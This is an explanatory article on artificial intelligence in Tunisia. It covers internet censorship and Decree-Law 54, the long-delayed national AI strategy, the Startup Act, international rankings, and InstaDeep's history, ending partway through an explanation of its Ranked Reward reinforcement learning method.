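# Artificial intelligence in Tunisia: national strategy, InstaDeep, the research community and digital rights

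## The Tunisian state and the internet, from the 2005 summit to Decree-Law 54

Tunisia is a North African country of about twelve million people. In artificial intelligence (AI) it is best known for InstaDeep, a company founded in Tunis in 2014 that the German drug maker BioNTech bought in 2023. Tunisia also has a sizeable research community, much of it abroad, and a government that has been trying to produce a national AI strategy since 2018. All of them work under rules on data and online speech that are older than any Tunisian AI policy and have changed closely with the country's politics.

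Zine El Abidine Ben Ali ruled Tunisia from 1987 until January 2011, when weeks of street protests drove him out of the country. An elected assembly wrote a new constitution, which took effect in 2014, and for some years Tunisia was regarded as the only democratic success of the Arab Spring. Kais Saied, a lecturer in constitutional law, won the presidency in 2019. He suspended parliament in July 2021 and dissolved it in 2022. His opponents call these moves a coup, while Saied has repeatedly promised not to become a dictator (Amara 2026, *Tunisian president eases cybercrime penalties after rights groups' criticism*). He began a second term in October 2024.

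### The summit and the Tunis Agenda

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) was a two-part United Nations meeting, held in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. A dispute over who should run the internet's address system dominated the summit. The United States government supervised ICANN, the Californian non-profit body that coordinates domain names, and many other governments wanted a role in overseeing it.

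The Tunis Agenda, the text that governments agreed at the second meeting, left that supervision with Washington but supplied a vocabulary and a forum for internet governance. It defined internet governance as the development and application by governments, companies and civil society, "in their respective roles", of shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures and programmes that shape how the internet evolves and how people use it. The phrase about roles is important because the text goes on to reserve public policy to states as a sovereign right and leaves companies the technical and economic side.

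The forum was the Internet Governance Forum, which the UN Secretary-General was to convene for discussion among these groups. It could identify emerging issues and make recommendations where appropriate, but it had no oversight function and could not make binding decisions. The text also called for "enhanced cooperation", a process that would let governments deal on an equal footing with international public policy on the internet, but not with day-to-day technical operations. Some states read this as a mandate for a new intergovernmental body, while others read it as a description of what existing organisations already did. Two UN working groups later failed to agree on recommendations.

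The General Assembly finished its twenty-year review of the summit in December 2025. It made the forum permanent, whereas earlier reviews had renewed it for fixed terms, and it kept the working definition from Tunis. The review did not resolve the old disagreement over enhanced cooperation.

This history has shaped the format of UN talks on AI more than their text. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both come directly from the Global Digital Compact of 2024, which builds on WSIS. Like the Internet Governance Forum that came out of the 2005 summit, the Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society but imposes no binding obligations. States still disagree, as they did then, about how far the other groups should share in decisions.

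### Filtering at home

Tunisia, which hosted the 2005 summit, ran one of the more thorough web filters of its day. Tunisian internet providers got their connection through a state body, the Tunisian Internet Agency, so a single set of machines could screen the whole country's traffic. The agency used SmartFilter, a commercial American product that sorts websites into categories, and added its own list of political targets. The OpenNet Initiative, a university consortium that tested filtering around the world, found that Tunisia blocked opposition sites, pages critical of the government's human rights record, pornography and tools for getting around the filter.

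The filter also hid the censorship by showing anyone who requested a blocked page a fake "404, file not found" error. Tunisians named the imaginary censor behind these errors Ammar 404.

The state enforced its internet controls with prison sentences as well as software. A court jailed Zouhair Yahyaoui, the founder of a satirical website, in 2002. In spring 2005, another court sentenced the lawyer Mohamed Abbou to three and a half years in prison after he published an online article comparing torture in Tunisian prisons with Abu Ghraib.

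Pressure on journalists and activists barely eased for the summit. Days before it opened, unknown men beat and stabbed Christophe Boltanski, a reporter for the French daily *Libération*, near his hotel in Tunis. Police stopped Tunisian and foreign groups from meeting to plan an alternative "citizens' summit", and the authorities refused entry to Robert Ménard, then head of Reporters Without Borders (RSF). When the Swiss president, Samuel Schmid, told the opening session that people should be able to speak freely inside and outside the hall, Tunisian television cut off his speech.

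### What ended in 2011 and what stayed

During the uprising of December 2010 and January 2011, Tunisians used Facebook to share videos that state television would not show. Ben Ali promised an end to internet censorship in his last televised speech, on 13 January, and the blocks came down within hours. He fled the next day. The Internet Agency's new management later argued in court against orders to resume filtering pornography. In 2011 the transitional government issued Decree-Law 115, a press law far more liberal than the one it replaced.

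The break changed practice and press law more than criminal law. Article 86 of the Telecommunications Code, which lets courts jail people for disturbing others over a public network, stayed in force, as did the criminal code's provisions on defamation. In 2013, the government set up a new surveillance body, the Technical Telecommunications Agency, to support investigations into crimes involving communication systems. A later government that wanted to prosecute online speech would therefore already have laws and an agency it could use.

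### Personal data and the identity card

In July 2004, Ben Ali's government had also passed a data protection law, one of the earliest in Africa. The law is strict on paper. Anyone who processes personal data must first declare it to the national data protection authority, the INPDP, and must normally have the consent of the person concerned. Processing sensitive data, such as health records, or transferring personal data abroad requires the authority's prior authorisation.

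Public bodies are largely exempt from these duties. State authorities, local councils and public administrative establishments need not declare their processing or ask for consent when they act for public security, defence or criminal prosecution, or when they need the data to carry out their ordinary legal tasks. Those tasks include almost anything a ministry does. The law therefore restricts a hospital start-up far more than it restricts the police, which matters when assessing the privacy promises of the 2026-2030 national AI strategy.

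The INPDP can grant or refuse authorisations, hear complaints, investigate, and refer suspected offences to the public prosecutor. It has the least power over processing covered by the exemption, because nobody has to declare that processing to it. Its independence is also limited, because the law gives the interior and defence ministries seats on it and its budget is tied to a ministry's.

The biometric identity card exposed the weakness. In 2016 the government sent parliament a bill to replace the paper-based card with one carrying an electronic chip and the holder's fingerprint. Digital rights groups and the INPDP objected, deputies amended the bill in committee, and the government withdrew it in January 2018. A second bill followed, and in March 2024 the parliament elected under Saied's constitution approved the card and a biometric passport, leaving the interior ministry to issue both.

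Critics were mainly concerned about where the fingerprints would be kept. If they are stored only on the chip, an official can use them only to check that the person at the counter is the cardholder. A central database lets the police search the whole population for a match to a fingerprint or a face. One breach also exposes everyone, and people can't change their fingerprints as they would a stolen password. Critics also wanted the law to state who may consult the data and who oversees them, and the INPDP, for the reasons given, was a weak safeguard. The government argued that the card would be harder to forge and would simplify dealings with the administration, and that travel documents had to meet international standards. Those are fair reasons for a chip, but none requires a central database of fingerprints.

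### Decree-Law 54

Saied issued Decree-Law 54, on offences involving information and communication systems, on 13 September 2022, when Tunisia had no sitting parliament. According to *Tunisia* (2023), a legal analysis by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, an earlier draft leaked in 2015 and met wide opposition from Tunisian civil society. The government approved a version in June 2018 but did not send it to parliament and never publicly explained why. The 2022 decree kept most of that version and added new offences.

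Much of Decree-Law 54 is ordinary cybercrime law. Its provisions on breaking into computer systems, intercepting data, and computer fraud and forgery roughly follow the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, the usual model for such laws. The rights group ARTICLE 19 faults several of them for omitting qualifiers, such as "without right" or dishonest intent, that protect people with a legitimate reason to act, though the article on hacking tools exempts scientific research and security work. Article 21 of the decree-law has no counterpart in the convention. It punishes deliberate misuse of other people's computer data with five years in prison, even if no one is harmed, and could plausibly be used against an investigative journalist working from leaked files.

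The decree is notorious for Article 24. The article originally set five years in prison and a fine of 50,000 dinars (about 17,000 US dollars) for anyone who deliberately used information systems to produce, promote or spread false news, rumours or forged documents, with the aim of infringing the rights of others, harming public security or defence, or spreading terror. Its second paragraph covered false content, or content containing personal data, meant to defame people, damage their reputation or incite attacks or hate speech. The third doubled the penalty if the target was a public official, bringing the prison term to ten years.

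ARTICLE 19 objects to the definition of the offence as well as the sentence. The decree does not define false news or rumour, and a rumour does not have to be false. A speaker with the required intention commits the offence even if no harm follows or was ever likely. The word "promote" is loose enough that a "like" on social media might count. Doubling the sentence when the target is a public official runs against a settled principle of human rights law that officials must tolerate more criticism than private citizens. The 2001 convention requires states to criminalise only one kind of content, images of child sexual abuse, and contains no provision on false news.

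Access Now, a digital rights organisation, points out that the press decree-law of 2011 already covered the offences in Article 24. A prosecutor could therefore choose between laws with very different penalties for the same statement on the radio.

The surveillance articles have received less attention but affect many more people. Article 6 requires telecommunications providers to keep data on every customer's identity, traffic and location for at least two years, whether or not the customer is a suspect. Four ministers acting together can lengthen the period. The convention has a much narrower requirement, that existing data be preserved for a specific investigation.

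Article 9 allows prosecutors, investigating judges and authorised police officers to order the handover of data, to search and seize it, and to collect traffic data in real time. Nobody has to notify the person concerned, even afterwards, so that person may never have a chance to appeal. Article 10 allows a prosecutor or an investigating judge to order the interception of the content of communications, by a written and reasoned decision, when the investigation "requires" it. The rights group ARTICLE 19 found no time limit and no restriction to serious crime. The power extends to offences in the decree that carry as little as three months in prison.

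Companies that fail to cooperate risk dissolution, and their directors risk prison. A Tunisian telephone operator is much more exposed to these penalties than a foreign social network with no staff in the country. Article 34 lets Tunisian courts try offences that Tunisians commit abroad, which matters because many of the country's engineers and researchers are in Europe. However, a foreign court may refuse extradition where false news is not a crime.

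The authorities have always defended the decree as a necessary tool against cybercrime, false information and attacks on individuals and public order. Some of its articles serve that purpose, but most of the cases that made it known were of a different kind.

### Who has been prosecuted

There is no reliable total of cases under Decree-Law 54. RFI's *Tunisie*, a report by the French international broadcaster, gives about sixty since 2022. Non-governmental organisations compiled that figure and could count only documented cases that families had made public, so it is best taken as a minimum. In October 2026, Zied Dabbar, the head of the national journalists' union, counted some twenty journalists facing criminal charges over their reporting or posts, and four in prison. Amara (2026), in *Tunisian journalists fear jail again as freedoms erode*, reports his count without limiting it to Decree-Law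 54. It excludes the lawyers, activists and ordinary Facebook users included in the sixty. The two figures overlap to an unknown extent, so they should not be added together.

The first prosecutions came quickly. Access Now lists cases against Sami Ben Salama, a former member of the electoral commission who had criticised its board, and Hamza al-Obeidi, an activist who had called for revolution in a Facebook post.

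The best-known defendant is Sonia Dahmani, a lawyer and television commentator. In May 2024, during a studio discussion of whether migrants from sub-Saharan Africa wanted to settle in Tunisia, she asked ironically what extraordinary country the others were talking about. Police arrested her on 11 May inside the headquarters of the Tunis bar association. That July, a court sentenced her to a year in prison under Article 24. An appeal court reduced the sentence to eight months, but by then prosecutors had opened further cases over other remarks. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) counts at least five, all linked to her media commentary.

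Dahmani left prison on conditional release on 27 November 2025, after about a year and a half, but other cases against her continued. On 13 April 2026 an appeals court upheld another conviction, with an eighteen-month sentence, according to CPJ's *Decree-Law 54* page. She was still free when her sister Ramla spoke to CPJ that spring. Ramla described the sentence as a way to force the family into silence, since Dahmani "could be taken to prison the next day". At least two cases against Dahmani were still open. CPJ knew of at least three other journalists and commentators who had been sentenced to prison but had no date for serving their sentences.

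Not every such case was brought under Decree-Law 54. The broadcasters Borhen Bsaies and Mourad Zeghidi were each sentenced to a year in prison in May 2024 for false news and defamation under the decree, but prosecutors later pursued them separately over money laundering and tax. The newspaper editor Ghassen Ben Khelifa was sentenced to two years in March 2026 over a social media page that the authorities linked to him. He was arrested in September 2022, the month Saied issued the decree, so it is unsafe to assume he was charged under it without seeing the charges. *Tunisia Rewrote Article 24 of Decree 54* (Benabdallah, 2026), a blog post relaying Human Rights Watch, reports that courts sentenced three more journalists, Zied El Heni, Haythem El Mekki and Khaoula Boukrim, in the summer of 2026 under the decree and the Telecommunications Code. Even if Article 24 had been repealed outright, prosecutors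 could still have used the Telecommunications Code, which predates the decree.

### The amendment of September 2026

RSF, the journalists' union, the Tunisian League for Human Rights and Access Now jointly demanded the repeal of Article 24. Members of parliament proposed amendments in February 2024 and again in 2025. Saied eventually changed the text himself. The Council of Ministers discussed a draft on 29 September 2026, and the official gazette published it the next day as Decree-Law 2026-1.

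The amendment replaces the prison term for a first offence with a fine of 10,000 to 20,000 dinars, according to Xinhua's *Tunisia amends cybercrime law to replace prison terms with fines* (2026), which reports the gazette text. A repeat offence carries six months in prison and a fine of 50,000 dinars. Penalties still double when the target is a public official, which implies a fine of up to 40,000 dinars for a first offence and a year in prison for a second. Fethi's *Décret 54* (2026) adds that judges may not apply the criminal code's rules on mitigating circumstances to repeat offenders.

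allAfrica's *Tunisie* (2026), a reprint from the Tunis daily *La Presse*, describes this as the first revision of the 38-article decree. The revision replaces only one article, leaving in place the provisions on data retention, data access and interception, and the five-year term in Article 21. The new Article 24 defines the offence in almost the same words as the old one, so the complaints about undefined rumours and unproven harm still apply. A fine of 10,000 dinars is a large sum for a freelance reporter in Tunisia, and a journalist who covers officials and has already paid one such fine risks prison for a later story.

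Even so, Amara calls the change a rare retreat by the president, made hours after civil society groups led by the UGTT, the main trade union federation, announced a national march over rights and freedoms. It is unclear whether the planned march prompted the change, since the cabinet had discussed the draft the day before. Haddad (2026), in *Décret 54*, reports that Oussama Bouagila, RSF's director for North Africa, called it a gesture in the right direction but not enough to meet international standards on press freedom. Two weeks later Tunisia ranked 137th in RSF's press freedom index, more than fifty places lower than five years earlier.

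When the text came out, Noureddine Hlaoui wrote in a *La Presse* column, which allAfrica reprinted on 2 October, that nobody knew whether the new penalties would apply to pending proceedings and past convictions, though jurists held that final judgments were not affected. The first article of Tunisia's criminal code supports the jurists' view. It gives defendants the benefit of a milder law that comes after the act but before final judgment, so those still awaiting trial have a good argument for a fine instead of prison, and those whose convictions are final would need a pardon or some other act of clemency. If courts count a conviction under the old article as a first offence, one more post could mean six months in prison under the repeat-offence clause.

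## The national AI strategy and the Startup Act, 2018 to 2026

The new Article 24 went from cabinet to gazette in a day, but the national AI strategy, on which work began in spring 2018, had still not been published at the end of August 2026. Since work began, Tunisia has had seven heads of government, and responsibility for AI policy has moved from the research administration to the industry ministry and then to the ministry of communication technologies.

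### The 2018 process

The Secretary of State for Research set up a task force to oversee the project and a steering committee to devise a method and an action plan, according to *National AI Strategy* (2018), an announcement by ANPR, the state agency for promoting scientific research. ANPR and a UNESCO chair in science and innovation policy, a university programme that carries UNESCO's name, planned a launch workshop for the afternoon of 20 April 2018 at the national engineering school in Tunis. Fakhri Karray of the University of Waterloo in Canada was scheduled to give a 45-minute plenary talk. Jelel Ezzine would then have half an hour to present the committee's framework, method and action plan before the discussion.

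The announcement argues for a strategy but does not set one out, and it mentions no budget. It quotes Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and warns that countries that fall behind will be mere consumers. A year later, Seixas (2019) noted in *AI Ethical Guidance*, a set of slides for an International Telecommunication Union forum in Tunis on 23 and 24 April, that the strategy had first been due in the first quarter of 2019. That deadline had already passed when the forum met. The 2018 process never produced a published strategy.

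### The 2021 roadmap

The next plan came from a different part of the state. OECD's *Tunisia AI Roadmap* (2025), an entry in the organisation's database of AI policies, lists three responsible bodies: the ministry of industry, mines and energy, the national research and innovation programme, and the public procurement authority. Many of the roadmap's aims, such as raising awareness and "demystifying" AI, are hard to measure. The more concrete aims were to establish cloud and high-performance computing, adopt open-data policies, run pilot projects in public bodies and companies, and move research into industry.

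The OECD entry classes the roadmap as non-binding guidance for 2021 to 2025 and gives no budget or results against the objectives. It marks the initiative as "complete", probably only because the period ran out. Tunisia's contact point added the entry in July 2025, when the roadmap had less than six months left. The computing infrastructure, at least, was still missing a year later.

The OECD's *AI initiatives from Tunisia* lists three companion measures: a group of public-sector AI use cases from 2019, a 2021 roadmap to help start-ups win public contracts, and a 2021 draft amendment to the intellectual property law that would allow the protection of algorithms. The roadmap may explain why the procurement authority was involved. Copyright usually covers a program's code but leaves the underlying method free for others to use, so the amendment would be a real change, and a debatable one for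 small firms that build on other people's methods. The database still lists it as a draft.

Some public bodies went ahead on their own. In February 2025 Adel Chouari, the director of the national business register, announced that the register would use AI from March to search and reserve company names and to help users who read neither Arabic nor French, according to L'Économiste Maghrébin's *L'intelligence artificielle au service du Registre national des entreprises* (2025). Two months later the Virtual University of Tunis, the public distance-learning university, organised a workshop with thirteen universities on a separate five-year plan for AI in teaching and research, according to L'Économiste Maghrébin's *Mobilisation pour une stratégie tunisienne d'intégration de l'IA dans l'enseignement supérieur* (2025).

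### The 2026-2030 strategy

The government announced a national AI strategy again at the end of 2023. It described the strategy as "almost complete" in November 2024 and as about to be unveiled in mid-2025, according to allAfrica's *L'Intelligence artificielle au pays* (2026), a reprint from *La Presse*. The article quotes Imed Hanana, a consultant and former president of a Tunisian AI association, who said that no official publication had followed and that Tunisia "communicates about AI faster than it builds it".

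On 15 August 2026, the head of government, Sarra Zaafrani Zenzri, chaired a restricted ministerial council on digital projects, where Sofiane Hemissi, the minister of communication technologies, presented an outline of an AI strategy for 2026 to 2030. The official account, Gouvernement tunisien's *متابعة تقدم إنجاز مشاريع التحول الرقمي محور مجلس وزاري مضيّق* (2026), reports 114 digital projects under way, some of them more than 90% finished, and 34 digital service centres installed across 21 governorates. It also announces a phone application for more than forty administrative services. Zenzri told the meeting that monitoring must rest on exact performance indicators, but the account gives no budget, numerical target, timetable or text for the AI strategy.

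To support its case, the government cites Tunisia's internationally reputed engineers and academics, its rank of 29th in the world for scientific publications on AI, the Startup Act, and a location between Europe, Africa and the Arab world from which to export digital services. allAfrica's *Le pays entre dans le Top 30 mondial des publications scientifiques* (2026) adds that the authorities want to protect privacy and constitutional rights while strengthening national sovereignty.

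The publication rank is good for a small country, but the official account doesn't name the index, and a count of papers doesn't measure their quality or show whether any Tunisian company uses them. The privacy promise is harder to believe because the 2004 data law exempts most of what ministries do, and the government has not explained how the strategy would close that gap.

Writing in *Souveraineté numérique* two days after the council, Bahoury (2026) called the strategy vague. That is fair on the public record. An outline for ministers often comes before a published text, and a government may reasonably decide its priorities before its funding, but this plan starts in 2026 and ministers did not discuss its headings until two-thirds of the year had passed.

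Hemissi gave a further outline on 6 November, when he presented his ministry's plans during the review of the 2027 state budget. Fethi (2026), in *2027, l'année de l'accélération de la souveraineté numérique et de l'intelligence artificielle*, lists four priorities:

- digitising public services, starting with the procedures people use most
- digital sovereignty and wider use of AI
- digital infrastructure
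- adapting the law to the digital economy

AI therefore shares one of the four priorities with sovereignty. All four belong to the national development plan for 2026 to 2030. The uses the ministry has in mind are analysing data, automating some procedures and supporting decisions in the administration, which involve adopting AI more than building it.

### The ATUGE white paper

ATUGE, an association of Tunisian graduates of French elite schools, published its own national strategy days before the August council. It presented the white paper alongside the Tunisia Global Forum and released it for anyone to discuss and amend. According to allAfrica's *L'Atuge dévoile son Livre Blanc pour le pays* (2026), ATUGE puts AI adoption in Tunisia at 12.7% at the end of 2025, in line with the region but below what the country could reach, and counts 4,120 software developers per million inhabitants. But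 it also points to the lack of large data centres and nationally controlled computing power, the emigration of skilled people, and poorly equipped small and medium-sized firms, which make up 90% of the economy.

ATUGE recommends what it calls "frugal" AI. Tunisia should improve what exists before creating new bodies, share resources, test projects before extending them, and judge each by measurable results. ATUGE sets out five principles. The state should identify needs before choosing technology, and build energy, data and computing capacity in stages. Rights, security and transparent algorithms should be part of the design. Tunisia should also keep and retrain talent, including people abroad, and organise cooperation between the state, researchers, companies and civil society.

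ATUGE and the government agree on most of the goals, and both treat talent as the country's main asset, but ATUGE is franker about the weaknesses. It warns that generative AI threatens outsourced services first, which Tunisia sells to European clients, whereas the official account of the August council presents the export of digital services only as an opportunity. The white paper also recommends sizing investments by actual demand and not by imitation of other countries, which gives a basis for rejecting projects. It has no official standing, and ATUGE, as an association, can't commit public money or reorganise a ministry's data.

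### Computing capacity

Training large AI models takes thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), and even running a smaller model for a hospital or a bank requires some. Hanana, the consultant, says Tunisia's clearest shortage is of GPUs, storage and large-scale finance. He names several local investment funds, including the state-backed ANAVA and the private 216 Capital, but calls the whole venture capital sector modest compared with the cost of a national computing facility. He thinks most Tunisian start-ups cannot train advanced models without heavy public and private support. Tunisia launched 5G in early 2025, but he says companies also need affordable fibre to take AI beyond small trials.

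Mohamed Hamdi, an expert with the Arab ICT Organization, argues in allAfrica's *Où se situe le pays dans les classements internationaux ?* (2026) that dependence on imported servers and chips is a problem of sovereignty. He says nearly sixty Arab and African countries have no laboratory that can test AI hardware or software for security. He cites a Saudi chip project as an example of a response, but its announced investment of 100 billion dollars is well beyond Tunisia's means. ATUGE's staged approach seems more realistic. A shared facility for universities and firms, enlarged as they fill it, would meet most present needs. A testing laboratory would also cost far less than a chip industry.

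Data is a further constraint, though assessments of it conflict. Dejoui (2026), in *La Tunisie, solide sur les données, à la traîne sur le calcul*, reads Tunisia's latest result in an international index as solid on data but behind on computing. Hanana describes health, tax and telecommunications data as plentiful but scattered, siloed within institutions and unevenly digitised. Both can be right, since a country can collect a lot of data that its developers have no practical way to use.

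### The Startup Act

Tunisia enacted the Startup Act on 17 April 2018, three days before the AI workshop. Unlike the strategy, it had an administration to run it within a year. The law is not specific to AI. It creates a startup label, which is required for most of the law's benefits.

The minister responsible for the digital economy awards the Startup Act label based on the opinion of the College of Startups, a committee with members from the public and private sectors. A company must be less than eight years old, with fewer than 100 employees and less than 15 million dinars in turnover or assets. Individuals, investment funds or foreign start-ups must hold more than two-thirds of its capital, a rule that keeps large groups from getting the label for their subsidiaries. The committee also judges whether the company has an innovative business model and could grow fast. Founders can apply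 before they have registered a company.

The Startup Act lets public and private sector employees take a year's leave, renewable once, to start a company and return to their old jobs afterwards. Up to three founders per company can draw a state stipend for a year. The company pays no corporate tax while it holds the label, the state covers its social security contributions, and investors pay no tax on gains from selling its shares.

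The foreign-currency account may help an AI company more than the tax relief. The dinar is not freely convertible, and an ordinary Tunisian firm needs authorisation for many payments abroad. A company with the Startup Act label can keep foreign earnings and investment in this account and spend them without asking the central bank each time. That makes it much easier to rent GPUs from an American cloud provider, which small firms do because Tunisia has little computing power of its own.

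Tunisia had awarded about a thousand startup labels by the mid-2020s. This shows that founders want the label and that the committee works, but it is much weaker evidence of the law's effect. The committee awards labels for a company's promise, so the total doesn't measure revenue, survival or how many of the companies work on AI, and some of them would have existed anyway. New public investment funds arrived together with the law, so even a rise in company creation would be hard to attribute to either one. InstaDeep is older than both. The Startup Act can most safely be credited with the obstacles it removed directly, particularly those on foreign currency and leave from a job.

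### What the rankings measure

Tunisia ranks 88th out of 195 governments in the 2025 Government AI Readiness Index, with 42.23 points out of 100. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, compiles the index to estimate how well governments are prepared to use AI. In 2019 Tunisia was 54th, and Kenya was the only African country ahead of it. The fall of 34 places is consistent with Tunisia making little or no progress while other countries advanced, but it doesn't show that Tunisia became less prepared, because Oxford Insights has since rebuilt its method and many other governments have published strategies. Hamdi, the expert with the Arab organisation, gave the rank as 90th of 188 in September 2026, probably citing the 2024 edition, which covered 188 governments.

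The Global Index on Responsible AI instead measures whether a country has policies, rules and protections for using AI responsibly. Tunisia ranks 110th of 135 countries in the 2026 edition, with 16.37 points against a world average of about 35, according to *IA responsable* (Khdimallah, 2026). It scores 49.22 for enabling conditions, such as infrastructure and institutions, 23.52 for trust and safety, and zero for AI policy. Morocco is 63rd, Libya 78th and Algeria 123rd. Few people would say that Libya, which has had rival governments for most of the past decade, governs technology better in practice than Tunisia, so the scores probably depend to some degree on documents rather than practice. Tunisia's zero for AI policy is still informative, because a published strategy is one of the easier things for a government to produce.

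Tunisia does much better in rankings of talent. It shares second place in Africa with Egypt, behind South Africa, in the 2025 AI Talent Readiness Index. Hamdi says it is among the world's top ten for skills but 71st of 83 in the index compiled by Tortoise, a British media company. He attributes the difference to a legal and institutional setting that keeps those skills from reaching companies and public services. His organisation has started its own index, Al-Moustaqbal ("the future"), because it thinks the international ones neglect conditions in Arab countries.

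### The ITCEQ study of companies

In May 2026, ITCEQ, a state institute that studies competitiveness, published the most detailed evidence on business use of AI, in a study by Olfa Bouzaiene. She drew on a survey of Tunisian companies' digital transformation and on the concept of absorptive capacity, which Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal set out in 1990. According to this concept, a firm benefits from outside knowledge only if it can acquire, assimilate, transform and exploit it. Bouzaiene sorted the companies into five profiles with a form of principal component analysis, a statistical method that condenses many survey answers into a few scores, and proposed three routes by which firms might adopt AI.

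According to African Manager's *ITCEQ report on AI in Tunisia*, 86% of the companies surveyed regard new technologies as a driver of innovation, but only 19% say they have innovated and 11% use public incentives for research and development. The most common obstacles are lack of money (70.9%) and lack of digital skills (63.3%). Selmi (2026), in *IA et digitalisation*, adds that 7.8% of companies are digitally mature enough to introduce AI on a large scale, a figure that made headlines.

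The 7.8% figure is an estimate of readiness, not the share of companies that use AI. The study groups AI with cloud services, big data and blockchain, so it can't show how many companies use AI, and renting online storage is a much smaller step than running a model on company data. All the answers are also self-reported. Of the private companies, 72.5% say they have software for managing the whole business, but Krimi (2026), in *50% من المؤسسات التونسية منخرطة في الرقمنة*, reports that Bouzaiene told national radio in June that only half of companies are digitising or trying to. Both figures can be right only if many firms own systems they barely use.

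African Manager raises further objections. It correctly notes that a survey taken at one moment can't show the path a company follows over time, so the three routes remain hypotheses. It also faults the study for ignoring restrictions on foreign currency and the emigration of engineers, both of which bear directly on the two main obstacles. Its complaint that the first two dimensions capture only 46% of the variation is weaker. Such a share is common for surveys with many questions, though it does mean that the five profiles aren't sharply separated.

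Employers describe a similar situation. In October 2026, Kais Sellami, who heads the national federation of information technology companies, said Tunisian firms were moving into AI slowly, though he saw growing awareness among the large ones. He was speaking at an event at the employers' headquarters on the need to move beyond individual experiments with consumer tools, as allAfrica's *À l'UTICA, Kais Sellami juge « lent » l'engagement des entreprises tunisiennes dans l'IA* (2026) reports.

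### Positions abroad

Tunisia's representatives talk about AI mainly in terms of sovereignty. On 10 July 2026, Hemissi told a ministerial meeting at the WSIS Forum in Geneva, the yearly follow-up to the 2005 summit, that the national strategy rests on the primacy of human beings, national and data sovereignty, and respect for ethical, cultural and social values. African Manager's *La Tunisie mise sur l'IA, la souveraineté des données et l'investissement* (2026) takes this from a ministry statement. These principles did not commit Tunisia to anything, and Hemissi presented them to other governments five weeks before his colleagues in the council reviewed the strategy's outline.

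Tunisia has made its formal commitments on AI jointly with other states, and most are not binding. In 2021 it and the other 192 member states of UNESCO adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which is not a treaty. In its 2024 continental AI strategy, the African Union urges its members, including Tunisia, to write national strategies but can't compel them to. The Arab ICT Organization is based in Tunis, but hosting it does not bind Tunisia to its proposals. An entry in the OECD database contains information supplied by a government and does not mean that the government endorses the OECD's AI principles. Tunisia's most closely related binding commitment is Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, which it joined in 2017 and which applies to AI systems whenever they process information about people.

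## InstaDeep, from Tunis in 2014 to BioNTech

Karim Beguir and Zohra Slim founded InstaDeep in Tunis in 2014, four years before the government began work on an AI strategy. Beguir grew up in Tataouine, in southern Tunisia, studied applied mathematics in France and the United States, and worked in finance for JPMorgan and Bank of America. Slim taught herself computing. They started with two computers and $2,000, according to *InstaDeep CEO takes AI from Tunis to London* (Khiri, 2024).

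InstaDeep's founders tried website development and then virtual and augmented reality before turning to AI, and for years they paid themselves no salary. Thomas (2024), in *African AI pioneer InstaDeep ready for future after €500m takeover*, reports that Beguir settled on AI after he worked through a technical research paper and was surprised to find that he already knew the mathematics.

### The move to London

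InstaDeep struggled to find customers in Tunisia. Today Africa's *Inside InstaDeep's Journey* puts the company's early sales there at a few thousand dollars and quotes Beguir on the "complete disbelief" he met when he proposed to do AI in the country. InstaDeep did sell an early product to a buyer in London.

Accounts differ on when InstaDeep moved its headquarters to London. Endole's *Instadeep Ltd*, a profile drawn from the British company register, gives 8 October 2015 as the date of incorporation in the UK. Sifted's *Winning in AI will require millions more GPUs. Can Europe get there?* (2025) dates the move to 2016, while Thomas says the London office opened in 2018. The founders may have registered the company first and staffed the office later. By May 2019 the company described itself as headquartered in London.

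The usual explanation is that InstaDeep wanted to be a global company. TechCrunch's *InstaDeep’s acquisition is a classic case of an African startup gone global* adds that government policy made Tunisia a difficult place to run a start-up or raise venture capital, so most founders registered abroad. The Startup Act of 2018 eased some of those difficulties, but too late to affect the decision if the earlier dates are right. InstaDeep still benefited from the act's five-year exemption from employer taxes, which Beguir told Thomas had let the company hire more people.

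InstaDeep funded itself from revenue until its Series A, its first large funding round. The company announced that it had raised 7 million dollars (InstaDeep, 2019) in a round led by the private equity firm AfricInvest, with participation from Endeavor Catalyst, a New York fund. TechCrunch's sources put the round at 8.5 million and the company's value at 30 million. Individual investors also took part, according to London TechWatch, and later additions from them could explain the difference. InstaDeep then had 78 employees, more than 30 of them in Tunisia, according to BusinessCloud.

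In January 2022 InstaDeep (2022) announced a second round of 100 million dollars, more than ten times the size of the first, led by Alpha Intelligence Capital and CDIB. The other investors included Google, BioNTech, the venture arm of the German railway Deutsche Bahn, and the Abu Dhabi firms G42 and Chimera. All other Tunisian start-ups together raised 17 million dollars that year. Startup Tunisia's *InstaDeep raises $100 million from the world's largest investors* (2022), a notice on the state's start-up portal, still called InstaDeep a Tunisian start-up.

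### Learning to make decisions

InstaDeep built its business on problems with too many possible answers to check one by one, such as how to load a container or in what order to send trains through a junction. Its main method is reinforcement learning, in which a program makes a series of choices, receives a numerical reward for the outcome, and adjusts itself so that choices that led to high rewards become more likely. After many thousands of attempts, it can become very good at a task without being given worked solutions.

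Games suit this method because a program can play against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go that way in 2017. A win earned +1 and a loss −1, and the opponent improved as fast as the learner, so the games never became too easy or too hard. Packing boxes has no opponent. A program that fills 84% of a container gets a score of 0.84, but that score alone isn't enough to determine whether the result was good.

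Laterre, Fu, Jabri and colleagues at InstaDeep proposed a way around this in *Ranked Reward* (2018). Their program packs a set of boxes, using a neural network to suggest promising placements and a tree search to look several placements ahead. It then compares the final score with its recent scores. The program receives +1 if the new score is above a chosen percentile of those scores and −1 if it is below. A coin toss decides ties, except that a perfect score always earns +1. As the network trains on these results, its scores rise, and so does the threshold.

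Suppose the last ten scores, in ascending order, are 0.70, 0.72, 0.74, 0.75, 0.78, 0.80, 0.81, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.90, and the threshold is the 75th percentile. Counting up the list, the first score that at least 75% of the entries do not exceed is the eighth, 0.84. A new packing that scores 0.87 therefore earns +1, and one that scores 0.80 earns −1. After more training the list might run 0.82, 0.84, 0.85, 0.86, 0.87, 0.88, 0.89, 0.91, 0.92, 0.94. The eighth score is now 0.91, so the same 0.87 that counted as a win earlier counts as a loss. (The real list is much longer than ten.)

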